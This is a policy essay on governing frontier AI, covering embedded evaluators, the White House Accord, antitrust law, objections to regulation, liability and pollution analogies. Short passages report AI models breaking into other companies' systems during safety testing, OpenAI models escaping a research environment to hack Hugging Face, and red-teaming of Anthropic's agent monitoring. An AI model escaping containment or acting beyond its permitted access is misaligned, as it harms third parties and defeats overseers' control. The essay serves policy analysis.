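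Accenture has far more staff than METR, but it also has a commercial interest in good relations with Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that Anthropic pays for its evaluation work. Anthropic agrees that the money should come from a shared fund or from government, and says it is paying directly because neither source exists yet. There are also no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

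Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still require METR to omit sensitive evidence, as it did in the November assessment of AI's contribution to research at the company. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement.

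Even evaluators without legal powers can find faults. METR reports that in 2026 one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal AI agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in fixing those. A finding that would delay an important model is a harder case, because the company alone decides how to respond. Evaluators may also miss a danger even with full access. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) found many open questions about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

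### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, extending some of these practices across much of the American industry. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. President Trump also signed, but Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers did not.

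The text is one page long. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits", which apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models. The September text contained no dates, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some in early December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force.

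| Layer | What the companies promised in September | What they agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent unintended hacking | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
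| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the work, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and see that the company fixes any problems | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

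The promises cover training as well as deployment, so they also apply to unreleased models. The Accord is broader than the EU's AI Act in this respect. The board committee could also be useful, because it gives an auditor someone to report to other than the managers who want to release the model.

But the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends, so a company with weak controls can pass if they work as designed. The minimum standards due in January are internal, so they can differ between companies. A developer under pressure could choose lenient standards and satisfy its auditor, much as it could write an undemanding framework under California's law.

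The companies face no stated penalty for breaking their promises. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The text names no auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026), and the December dates set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The Accord also doesn't limit speed, so a company could meet every deadline and still train its next model as fast as its computers allowed.

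Supporters of the Accord differ on what should follow it. Amodei calls it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks already considers it a success because the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text fits either view, because it allows that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but the companies promised to carry them out regardless (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). If politicians take the Accord as proof that legislation is unnecessary, it could delay the stronger rules that Amodei wants.

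### What companies will do without a law

Voluntary agreements work best for precautions that cost little relative to their benefits. Hiring an auditor is a small expense for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, and it may reassure customers and recruits. Once one company has shown that an audit is manageable, other companies have a harder time justifying a refusal. The same is true of publishing risk reports or sharing new testing methods.

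Agreements can also help competitors learn what the others know and are willing to do. The Accord's signatories promised to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. If one company shares its discovery that a certain kind of training makes models deceptive, its rivals can avoid the same mistake without slowing down. The companies may also learn that several of them would accept a stricter rule if it applied to all of them.

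Voluntary schemes can help prepare for such a rule. A law requiring embedded evaluators would need trained evaluators, a way to pay them and standards for what they report. Anthropic is now trying out all of these, and legislators can see from its problems with funding and redactions what they would have to settle. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would face many of the same questions.

The prospects are much worse when taking a precaution would make a company lose its place in the market. Recruits and customers may reward a developer for waiting two weeks before using a new model to build the next one, but probably not enough to make up for waiting three months while its rivals continue. That is one likely reason Anthropic's wait is so much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require. The Accord's signatories likewise agreed to auditors, teams and committees, which a company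 can add without falling behind, but did not promise to delay any release or training.

Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a critic whom Duball cites, concludes that reducing the harm requires legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the "race dynamics" between developers. Those who favour voluntary restraint can reply that companies might change these dynamics themselves by agreeing to slow down together. Such an agreement would remove the disadvantage of holding back alone, but it could also break the law.

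### The antitrust obstacle

Antitrust law exists to keep competitors from making agreements that harm their customers. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and agreements between competitors to produce less or launch later are a standard target. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models, their customers would wait longer for better products and might pay more for the existing ones. The agreement would closely resemble a cartel's, even if its only purpose was safety.

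Good intentions would be a weak antitrust defence for AI developers. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers who competed on price would do cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous, and said that an industry seeking an exemption on such grounds should ask Congress. AI developers would have to make a similar argument to the engineers'.

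The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Each may adopt a precaution on its own, so Anthropic's 14-day wait raises no obvious problem. Sharing test methods is easier to defend than fixing release dates, because it leaves every company free to compete. Companies may generally lobby together for a law that would slow all of them down. The legal risk of Pachocki's proposal for common limits is harder to judge. A limit that each company set for itself and kept regardless of what the others did would probably be legally safer than one they negotiated together.

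Amodei acknowledges the problem in his plan for coordination among companies in democratic countries, writing that some of the most useful forms are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, but customers can still sue and collect triple damages if they win. Congress could give more protection by exempting specified safety agreements. It could also set the pace by law, so that the companies would not need their own agreement. The Accord provides no antitrust exemption, and a president's approval of a pact does not by itself protect the companies that sign it.

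An exemption would need limits, because companies allowed to discuss when to release their models could use the same meetings to keep prices high or hinder new competitors. Congress could restrict what they discuss, require a government official to attend, and open the agreement to any developer willing to meet its terms.

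## The case against binding rules

Congress would be deliberately restraining competition whether it exempted safety agreements from antitrust law or imposed its own rules. Many people think that would do more harm than good, for different reasons. Some fear that rules would slow American companies down, others that they would protect the largest ones. Still others expect AI to spread slowly enough for ordinary law to keep up, or trust customers to punish unsafe products.

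### Innovation and national leadership

David Sacks, the investor who advises President Trump, warned in June 2026 that an "FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that approves medicines, could make the United States lose its lead over China. He estimated that lead at only six to nine months, so "every month counts" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models in blind coding tests. Sacks responded that America had won the internet through "permissionless innovation" and could win AI the same way, with targeted measures for the risks (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026).

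Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, made a similar case in September 2025 when he introduced the SANDBOX Act. The act would let companies ask the government to waive or change a federal regulation that obstructs their use of AI. A waiver would last two years, and the company would be responsible for reducing risks to health and consumers. In his remarks, published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*, he argued that judges already apply the law on negligence, contracts and consumer protection to AI. In February 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a summit in India that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control", as quoted in the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

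Sacks and Cruz accept that being first brings an advantage and that a competitor that holds back alone will fall behind. But they doubt that Congress can write a rule that binds every competitor, because an American law would restrict American companies and not Chinese ones such as Moonshot. Supporters of regulation can answer that this reasoning is part of the problem, since every country could use it to justify taking less care.

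Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, replies that China already has stricter laws than the United States on labelling data and identifying AI-generated content, and that America won the Cold War with strict rules on nuclear material. The Chinese laws probably do little to slow the training of frontier models, so they show only that Beijing is willing to regulate some uses of AI.

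The objection also applies to some rules much more than others. A compulsory wait would create the "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" that Sacks predicts, but reporting an incident or admitting an auditor would not. On his estimate of the American lead, Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between a fifth and a half of it if Chinese developers kept going and American ones could do nothing useful in the meantime. The actual loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models. Still, the rules that limit speed the most could also reduce the national lead the most.

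Cruz's own position has changed. A year after introducing the SANDBOX Act, he was negotiating the Senate bill that would let the government block some unsafe models.

### The June 2026 order and the unpublished framework

On his first day in office, Trump set out to free AI from government constraints. By May 2026, his White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Officials were worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because it was skilled at finding software weaknesses. Even Sacks said it was at the level of a cyber weapon, although he saw "very little evidence" of an imminent catastrophe from AI in general.

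On 2 June Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs officials to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose these partners together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The 30 days end with the release to partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The process is voluntary, and officials may not use the order to create a compulsory licence or permit.

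Opponents of regulation influenced the result. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, cites reports by Politico and others that Sacks called Trump to warn that the measure would slow innovation. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the signed order but said the government also needed the power to block dangerous releases.

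Officials presented the finished framework to companies at the White House on August 4 but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that day that the framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the underlying files private, and only those that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. It does not clearly define either of those last two criteria. Employees would have limited access to a model during its review, which could restrict a company's internal use of it. Five weeks later, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies still had no definition of a covered model, and that the framework set no public standard for reporting incidents.

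### Rules that protect the largest companies

Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves and keep competitors out. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him blaming the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Vice President JD Vance had already suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors.

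A requirement that is a small expense for a large company may ruin a small one, so a common rule could slow the race by removing most of the competitors. That would contradict the assumption behind the argument from racing that no company would lose its place under a common rule.

The unpublished framework has made this fear more concrete. Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that unnamed smaller and open-source labs worry about customers turning to "government-approved" closed models. One of her sources said only a handful of companies were in the room in August, but Fortune's *Baffling* (2026) reported that a variety of smaller companies attended.

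On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could enable regulatory capture and put smaller and open-source labs at a disadvantage (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signers range from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market R Street Institute. They are advocacy and policy groups rather than AI developers, so their letter is evidence that the fear is widespread, but not that any lab has lost business.

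These complaints are a better argument against secrecy than against binding rules. A small company could read a published law and challenge a decision under it in court, but it can't do either with a private understanding between officials and its largest rivals. In *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation and that it is hard to build a company when the rules keep changing.

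A law can also exempt small companies. Amodei says Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors, often by exempting those below a certain revenue or spending on training. If each of the FRONTIER Act's annual audits cost $5 million, a company at the $1 billion spending threshold would spend the equivalent of 1.5 per cent of its AI development spending on audits over three years. For a company that had spent $10 billion, the figure would be 0.15 per cent. This gives the larger company an advantage, but the price of computing would exclude far more competitors than the audits would.

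Open-weight models are harder to accommodate under binding rules. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify the model, and nobody can withdraw every copy or monitor how people use them. A law requiring developers to do either would in practice ban open release of the models it covered, whatever the developer's size. Sacks considers frontier AI "too powerful to centralize". In August he called proposed safety standards a "Trojan horse", and Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reports that he warned voluntary standards could become compulsory and disadvantage open models.

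The White House left open models out of its framework, although Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials were considering adding them. Supporters of binding rules can reply that open releases need more care beforehand because nobody can undo them. Both sides have a point, and better drafting would not remove the conflict, because a rule strict enough to stop a dangerous open release would also leave the most capable AI in fewer hands.

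### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that AI will transform society as soon as it becomes capable enough. Developers first have to turn new methods into products, people have to adopt them, and organisations have to change how they work. *AI as Normal Technology*, the pair's April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned them around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades too.

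*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, which gives society many chances to intervene after a model exists. This undercuts an assumption behind the argument from racing, that the speed and care of a few developers largely determine how much harm AI does. If adoption is slow, a few months' lead is also worth less, and developers have less reason to rush.

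Narayanan and Kapoor support some regulation. They think regulators such as the FDA help keep AI from spreading too fast in dangerous settings, and they write that governments "can and must regulate" new high-stakes uses. But according to Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, they object to aggressive safety laws, such as the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

Narayanan and Kapoor would invest in resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, rather than restrict what companies may release. Their examples in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* include helping hospitals and power grids find flaws in their software and screening orders for synthetic biological material. They see no bottleneck for AI comparable to the scarcity of enriched uranium, which nuclear controls could rely on.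 They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best, so restrictions would gain little time unless governments kept tightening them.

They concede that attackers do not need to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Harm can also occur before any customer uses a model, and slow adoption does not protect against that. Nolan reports that by August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that a model had broken into another company's systems during safety testing.

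Self-improvement is another difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor's account. In September 2025 they said the account would hold even if AI began to improve itself. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said it held "unless and until" there was a break with the past, such as through recursive self-improvement. He still thought no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

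Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have since made measuring progress towards self-improvement a main aim of their new research organisation (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. METR, by contrast, credited AI with most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Both findings can be true, because AI can greatly speed up human researchers before it can replace them.

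Even if self-improvement arrives soon, the point about publicly available models still holds. Rules for frontier developers may delay a dangerous capability but are unlikely to keep it scarce for long, so hospitals and power grids need better defences whether or not such rules exist.

### What customers can punish

A more general objection is that competition can give developers a reason to make their systems safer, because customers avoid unreliable products. On this view, speed and safety conflict much less than people who worry about racing assume. If a bank won't give an AI agent access to its accounts until the agent stops making mistakes, the developer that tests most thoroughly may win the bank's business.

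Self-driving cars offer some support. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the cars took over two decades to develop because safety concerns limited how quickly companies could expand road testing. But regulators were also monitoring the companies, so the case can't show what customers would have achieved alone. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* lists crashes caused by faulty software between 2021 and 2023, and predicts that companies will cut corners without sufficient regulation and clear standards. The crashes show that serious software errors reached the road, but not that competition caused those errors.

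Customers are best at punishing frequent failures that they can trace to a product, though they may discover even these late. The health software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed highly accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, a signal that doesn't help a doctor who has yet to spot the disease. Hospitals can detect such a failure because they see many patients and learn what happens to them.

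Customers cannot check for rare catastrophes this way. Suppose a careless developer's system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster, and a careful developer's has a 1 in 10,000 chance. After ten years, the careless developer has a 99 per cent chance of a clean record, compared with 99.9 per cent for the careful one. Customers would probably see two clean records and have no reason to prefer the safer company. Many customers who knew the odds might still not pay extra for the safer system if the victims would mostly be strangers.

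Reputation can protect outsiders somewhat when the harm is visible and people know who caused it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a research environment and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and tightened its controls. Kahn reports that it did so partly because of the incident and partly because an unreleased model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's own safety framework. OpenAI may have learned from the hack how to prevent another, but a company cannot learn this way if the first disaster is too severe to recover from.

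Governments can therefore leave much of the work on everyday reliability to customers and existing law. The objection is a good reason to limit special rules for frontier AI to severe harms, especially harms to third parties.

### What a delay costs

A rule that delays a useful model also postpones its benefits, which may include medical treatments as well as profits. The delay is worthwhile if the risk it removes outweighs the benefits it postpones:

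reduction in the probability of disaster × cost of the disaster > benefits per day × days of delay

Suppose a model would bring society $100 million in benefits a day. The table uses this invented figure to show the smallest reduction in risk that would justify each of the three review periods proposed for the June order.

| Length of review | Benefits postponed | Reduction needed if the disaster would cost $1 trillion | Reduction needed if it would cost $10 billion |
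|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $1.4 billion | 0.14 percentage points | 14 percentage points |
| 30 days | $3 billion | 0.3 percentage points | 30 percentage points |
| 90 days | $9 billion | 0.9 percentage points | 90 percentage points |

A 30-day review pays for itself if it lowers the risk of a $1 trillion disaster from, say, 1 per cent to 0.7 per cent. For a $10 billion disaster, the review could pay for itself only if the model had at least a 30 per cent chance of causing the disaster without it.

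Delaying a model's release also improves safety only if testers find faults that the developer then repairs, or if hospitals and banks use the time to improve their defences. Testers will probably find the most obvious faults first, so the last 60 days of a 90-day review may achieve less than the first 30, despite taking twice as long.

If a rival releases an equally capable model during the review, the public loses few of the benefits but also avoids little of the risk. If each review also delays every later model, the loss is greater than the table shows, because people wait longer for much better systems.

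Sacks and Bengio could both agree to weigh the risk a review removes against the delay it causes, and still disagree about whether to require one. Sacks sees little evidence that a catastrophe is coming, so in his view a review removes almost no risk. Bengio and colleagues think humanity could irreversibly lose control of AI, a loss so large that even a tiny reduction in its risk would justify a long delay. Opponents can fairly object that nobody knows how to measure a reduction that small.

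## Whether unsafe AI development resembles industrial pollution

A developer that skips a safety review keeps all the time it saves. Whether it would welcome a law requiring every developer to do one depends partly on how much of the added risk it bears. In the 2023 comparison to river pollution, the harm falls on other people, and economists have long used the same example to explain externalities. Keiser and Shapiro (2019), in *US Water Pollution Regulation over the Last Half Century*, trace the textbook example of a plant dumping waste in a river back to at least 1952. But some polluters depend on the water they pollute, which gives them much more reason to want a rule.

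### Three mills on a lake or a river

Suppose three mills share a lake and all need its water clean. Each can treat its waste for 6. Each mill's untreated waste does 9 in damage, which the mills share equally, so each loses 3. A mill that dumps its waste therefore saves 6 and loses 3, leaving it 3 ahead whatever the others do.

| Number of other mills that dump | Cost to a mill that treats its waste | Cost to a mill that dumps |
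|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 9 |

If each mill follows its own interest, all three dump their waste and each loses 9. If all three treated it, each would lose only 6. The mills are in the same position as the hockey players, and would all vote for a common rule.

If the mills were instead on a river above a town, the costs would be the same, but the town would bear all the damage. A rule would cost the mills 18 in total and spare the town 27. Society would gain 9, as it would on the lake, but the mills would oppose the rule. Better communication among them would not help, because dumping does not harm them, so someone else would have to impose the rule.

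In many real cases, the damage falls partly on the mills and partly on others. If all three mills dump, each loses 9 multiplied by the share of the damage that falls on the mills as a group. They will want a rule that costs each of them 6 only if that share is more than two thirds. If it is half, each mill loses 4.5 when all three dump, which is less than the rule would cost, so the mills would rather keep dumping.

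Polluters can have reason to support regulation even if they bear only a small share of the damage, as long as the damage is severe. Suppose each discharge does damage of 900 and only 1 per cent of it falls on the mills. Each mill then faces the same costs as on the lake and would support the rule. But the mills would reject any rule that cost them more than 9 each, although society would gain from one that cost each of them 800. Polluters can therefore sincerely ask for regulation and still want far less of it than the public needs.

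AI developers are in a similar position. In 2023, Bengio and colleagues warned that losing control of AI could cause mass deaths or even human extinction. Developers are a tiny fraction of humanity, so nearly all the harm would fall on others, but the harm to developers themselves would still be enormous.

AI developers almost entirely escape the consequences of many lesser harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from an expert panel from over 30 countries and international organisations, gives the example of AI systems used to make sexual images of people without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not reflected in the cost of developing the product. The report calls this a market failure and expects companies to have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or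 hard to trace.

On this reasoning, developers should be more willing to accept rules against catastrophes than rules against fraud or abusive images. Amodei's proposals fit this pattern, since the mandatory tests he wants concern severe risks such as biological weapons, though he may simply think that existing law handles other harms well enough. Developers' beliefs matter as much as their interests. A developer that considers a catastrophe very unlikely will expect any harm it causes to fall mainly on others, like a mill polluting a river, and will oppose a rule that a more worried rival supports.

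### Taxes, bargains and shared pastures

The economist Arthur Pigou proposed in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that governments tax activities that harm others. With a tax of 9 on each discharge, the mills on the river would treat their waste for 6, whether or not they cared about the town. On the lake, a tax of 6 would be enough, because each mill already bears 3 of the damage it causes. The government would not need to know what treatment costs. A mill whose treatment cost 12 would pay the tax and keep dumping, which is cheaper for society than treating the waste.

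To tax pollution, a government must measure the discharge and estimate the damage, but no instrument can measure how much a training run adds to the risk of catastrophe. A government could tax computing power instead, but careful and careless developers would pay the same tax for the same amount of computing, so the tax would slow both without rewarding safety. Keiser and Shapiro report that governments seldom use pollution taxes or tradable permits even for rivers and lakes. Permit markets are scarce partly because of fears that they would let pollution build up in particular places.

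Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the polluter and the victim may be able to settle the matter themselves. If the mills have a right to dump, the town can offer each of them 7 to treat its waste, which costs the mill 6. The mill makes a profit of 1, and the town spends 7 to avoid damage of 9. If the town has a right to clean water, a mill would have to pay at least 9 for permission to dump, so it treats its waste instead. The river is clean in both cases, and the law only determines who pays.

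Coase's result requires clear rights, low negotiation costs and a deal that the parties can enforce. He knew that negotiation is usually costly, and that the law's choice of who holds the right then affects the outcome. With AI, the potential victims of a catastrophe include everyone alive and people not yet born. They cannot negotiate as a group, and each would prefer that others paid. No one has settled whether a developer has a right to expose the world to a small chance of disaster. A handful of developers could negotiate with one another much more easily, if antitrust law allowed it, but they would have no reason to protect outsiders more than suited their own interests.

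*The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), by the ecologist Garrett Hardin, describes the kind of situation the mills on the lake face. In its main example, a pasture open to all, a herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole profit from it, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing. Hardin says pollution works the same way, except that people put something into the commons instead of taking something out. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by a majority of the people affected. The mills on the lake would agree to this, while on the river the townspeople would outvote the mills. With AI, the people affected live in every country and the developers mostly in two, so no existing electorate matches the people at risk.

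The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that communities often manage shared resources without private ownership or orders from a central government. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let a villager send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed through the winter, a limit his neighbours could easily check. The groups that lasted generally knew who belonged, gave members a say in the rules, employed monitors who answered to the members, and punished first offences lightly.

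Frontier developers have some of these advantages. They are few, they deal with each other repeatedly, and embedded evaluators could serve as monitors. But Ostrom studied only small-scale, renewable resources within one country, and she left out cases where users do major harm to outsiders, so her evidence mainly concerns harm that users do to one another. Small first penalties also work for a pasture because one extra cow doesn't ruin it, but they would be a poor response to a violation that could itself be catastrophic.

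### Making developers pay for the harm they cause

Liability works like Pigou's tax, except that the developer pays after the harm occurs, so nobody has to measure every system's risk in advance. The leading advocate of using it for AI is Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked mainly on climate law, according to AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to show that a developer failed to take reasonable care. Weil prefers strict liability, under which the developer pays even if it was careful. This gives the developer a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to require. In Noema, he compares frontier AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, which can also be abnormally dangerous.

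Legal liability works badly for the worst harms from AI, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a company can pay at most $100 billion and its system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected liability is at most $100 million.

- Expected harm: 1/1,000 × $10 trillion = $10 billion
- Expected payment: 1/1,000 × $100 billion = $100 million

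An AI company that expects to cause $10 billion of harm, but to pay for only 1 per cent of it, would refuse to spend $200 million on a precaution that removed the whole risk, because doing so would save the company only $100 million. A disaster might also leave no working courts in which victims could sue.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, by having courts award punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's own loss) when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have ended in catastrophe. The aim, according to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is to make the damages developers expect to pay roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause. The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models might be a candidate, though a court would have to decide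 how much it revealed about the chance of something far worse.

The company in the example still has $9.9 billion of expected harm to cover. If its system has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a near miss, an award of $99 billion would cover that harm, and the company could just about pay it. If the chance is 1 in 100, the award would have to be $990 billion, which is more than the company could pay. The harm from a catastrophe is 100 times what the company can pay, so near misses have to be about 100 times as common as catastrophes for the proposal to work fully.

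Compulsory insurance would let developers pay larger damages awards. Weil's framework includes insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of his talk. Insurers also have a reason to measure risk and charge careless developers more. But developers have little to insure against if they aren't liable to their victims. Weil and Arnold (2025) told California's advisers in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance is no substitute for liability.

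Other legal scholars give liability a smaller role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulators have proper rules. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem that developers impose risks on others. The disagreement is partly about who knows most about those risks. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, which usually understands its system better than a regulator does. That is an advantage only if the developer expects to pay damages and judges the danger realistically.

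In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepts that liability for near misses might teach companies to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He would therefore base the award largely on how much a precaution against the small accident would also reduce the chance of a catastrophe, with larger awards for larger reductions. To judge this, courts would need technical evidence that hardly exists yet.

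In a piece for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability has trouble with any catastrophe that comes without a near miss, and that it cannot address the harm that comes from racing itself. If one company's advance pushes its rivals to hurry, and a rival's rushed system then injures someone, a court could not sensibly make the first company pay, and no ordinary rule on compensation would require it to. A developer that moves the frontier may therefore make its competitors' systems more dangerous without being liable for it, whereas a mill that dumps its waste does not usually make its neighbours' waste more poisonous.

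Everyday harms raise a different problem because it is hard to prove who caused them. Suppose a criminal defrauds a pensioner with an app that one company built on another company's model. The pensioner may never learn which model it was. The model's developer, the app's maker and the criminal all contributed, and the pensioner's lawyer would have to link the loss to a particular design choice without seeing the developer's records. In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues judge it uncertain whether existing liability law can handle such cases, and say that AI agents acting with less human oversight add to the uncertainty.

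### What the Clean Water Act achieved

Cleveland once prohibited refineries from discharging oil into the Cuyahoga River, but the city rarely imposed the $10 fine. The river caught fire at least 13 times between 1868 and 1969. In 1972 Congress passed the Clean Water Act over President Nixon's veto. Its permits limited what each factory or treatment plant could discharge, and about 35,000 federal grants helped cities improve their sewage treatment. The grants resembled the payment that Coase's town might offer the mills, with taxpayers providing the money.

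The share of readings from rivers and lakes that showed water unsafe for fishing fell from nearly 30 per cent in 1972 to about 15 per cent in 2014. This alone does not show that the law worked, since some dirty factories moved abroad and others became more efficient.

In *Consequences of the Clean Water Act and the Demand for Water Quality* (2017), Keiser and Shapiro tried to isolate the effect of the Act's grants to treatment plants, using 50 million readings from 240,000 monitoring sites. They compared water downstream of treatment plants with water upstream, before and after each plant received a grant. A regional change such as a factory closure would tend to affect the water on both sides of a plant, whereas a better plant cleans only the water downstream. They found that the grants reduced pollution for up to 25 miles downstream and that the effect lasted 30 years. Making one mile of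 river fishable for a year cost about $1.5 million.

Penalties also reduced pollution. Keiser and Shapiro describe a study of about 250 paper mills in 28 states over 14 years, in which a fine on one mill was followed by lower reported emissions both at that mill and at others in the same state. An AI regulator with only a few developers to supervise might get a similar effect from a single credible penalty. By contrast, *Environmental Regulations, Air and Water Pollution, and Infant Mortality in India* (Greenstone and Hanna, 2014) found that India's water rules had no measurable effect. A shared rule that exists only on paper does not change what competitors expect of each other. The American law also left farms largely unregulated, and nitrates, which come mainly from farming, did not decline as most other pollutants did.

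Making rivers cleaner may have cost more than it was worth. Keiser and Shapiro collected estimates of the benefits and costs of 240 federal regulations from 1992 to 2017, most of which were forecasts made by the agencies themselves.

| Type of regulation | Total benefits for each $1 of cost | Share of rules whose costs exceeded their benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Rivers and lakes | $0.80 | 67% |
| Drinking water | About $5 | 20% |
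| Air pollution | About $12 | 8% |

Estimates of the benefits of cleaning up rivers and lakes are probably too low. Keiser, Kling and Shapiro (2018), in *The Low but Uncertain Measured Benefits of US Water Quality Policy*, reviewed about 20 evaluations. The median estimate was 37 cents of benefits per dollar of cost, but many of the evaluations left out effects on health. Flynn and Marcus (2021), in *A Watershed Moment*, found that Clean Water Act grants raised average birth weight downstream by 8 grams, a small gain that the earlier evaluations had missed.

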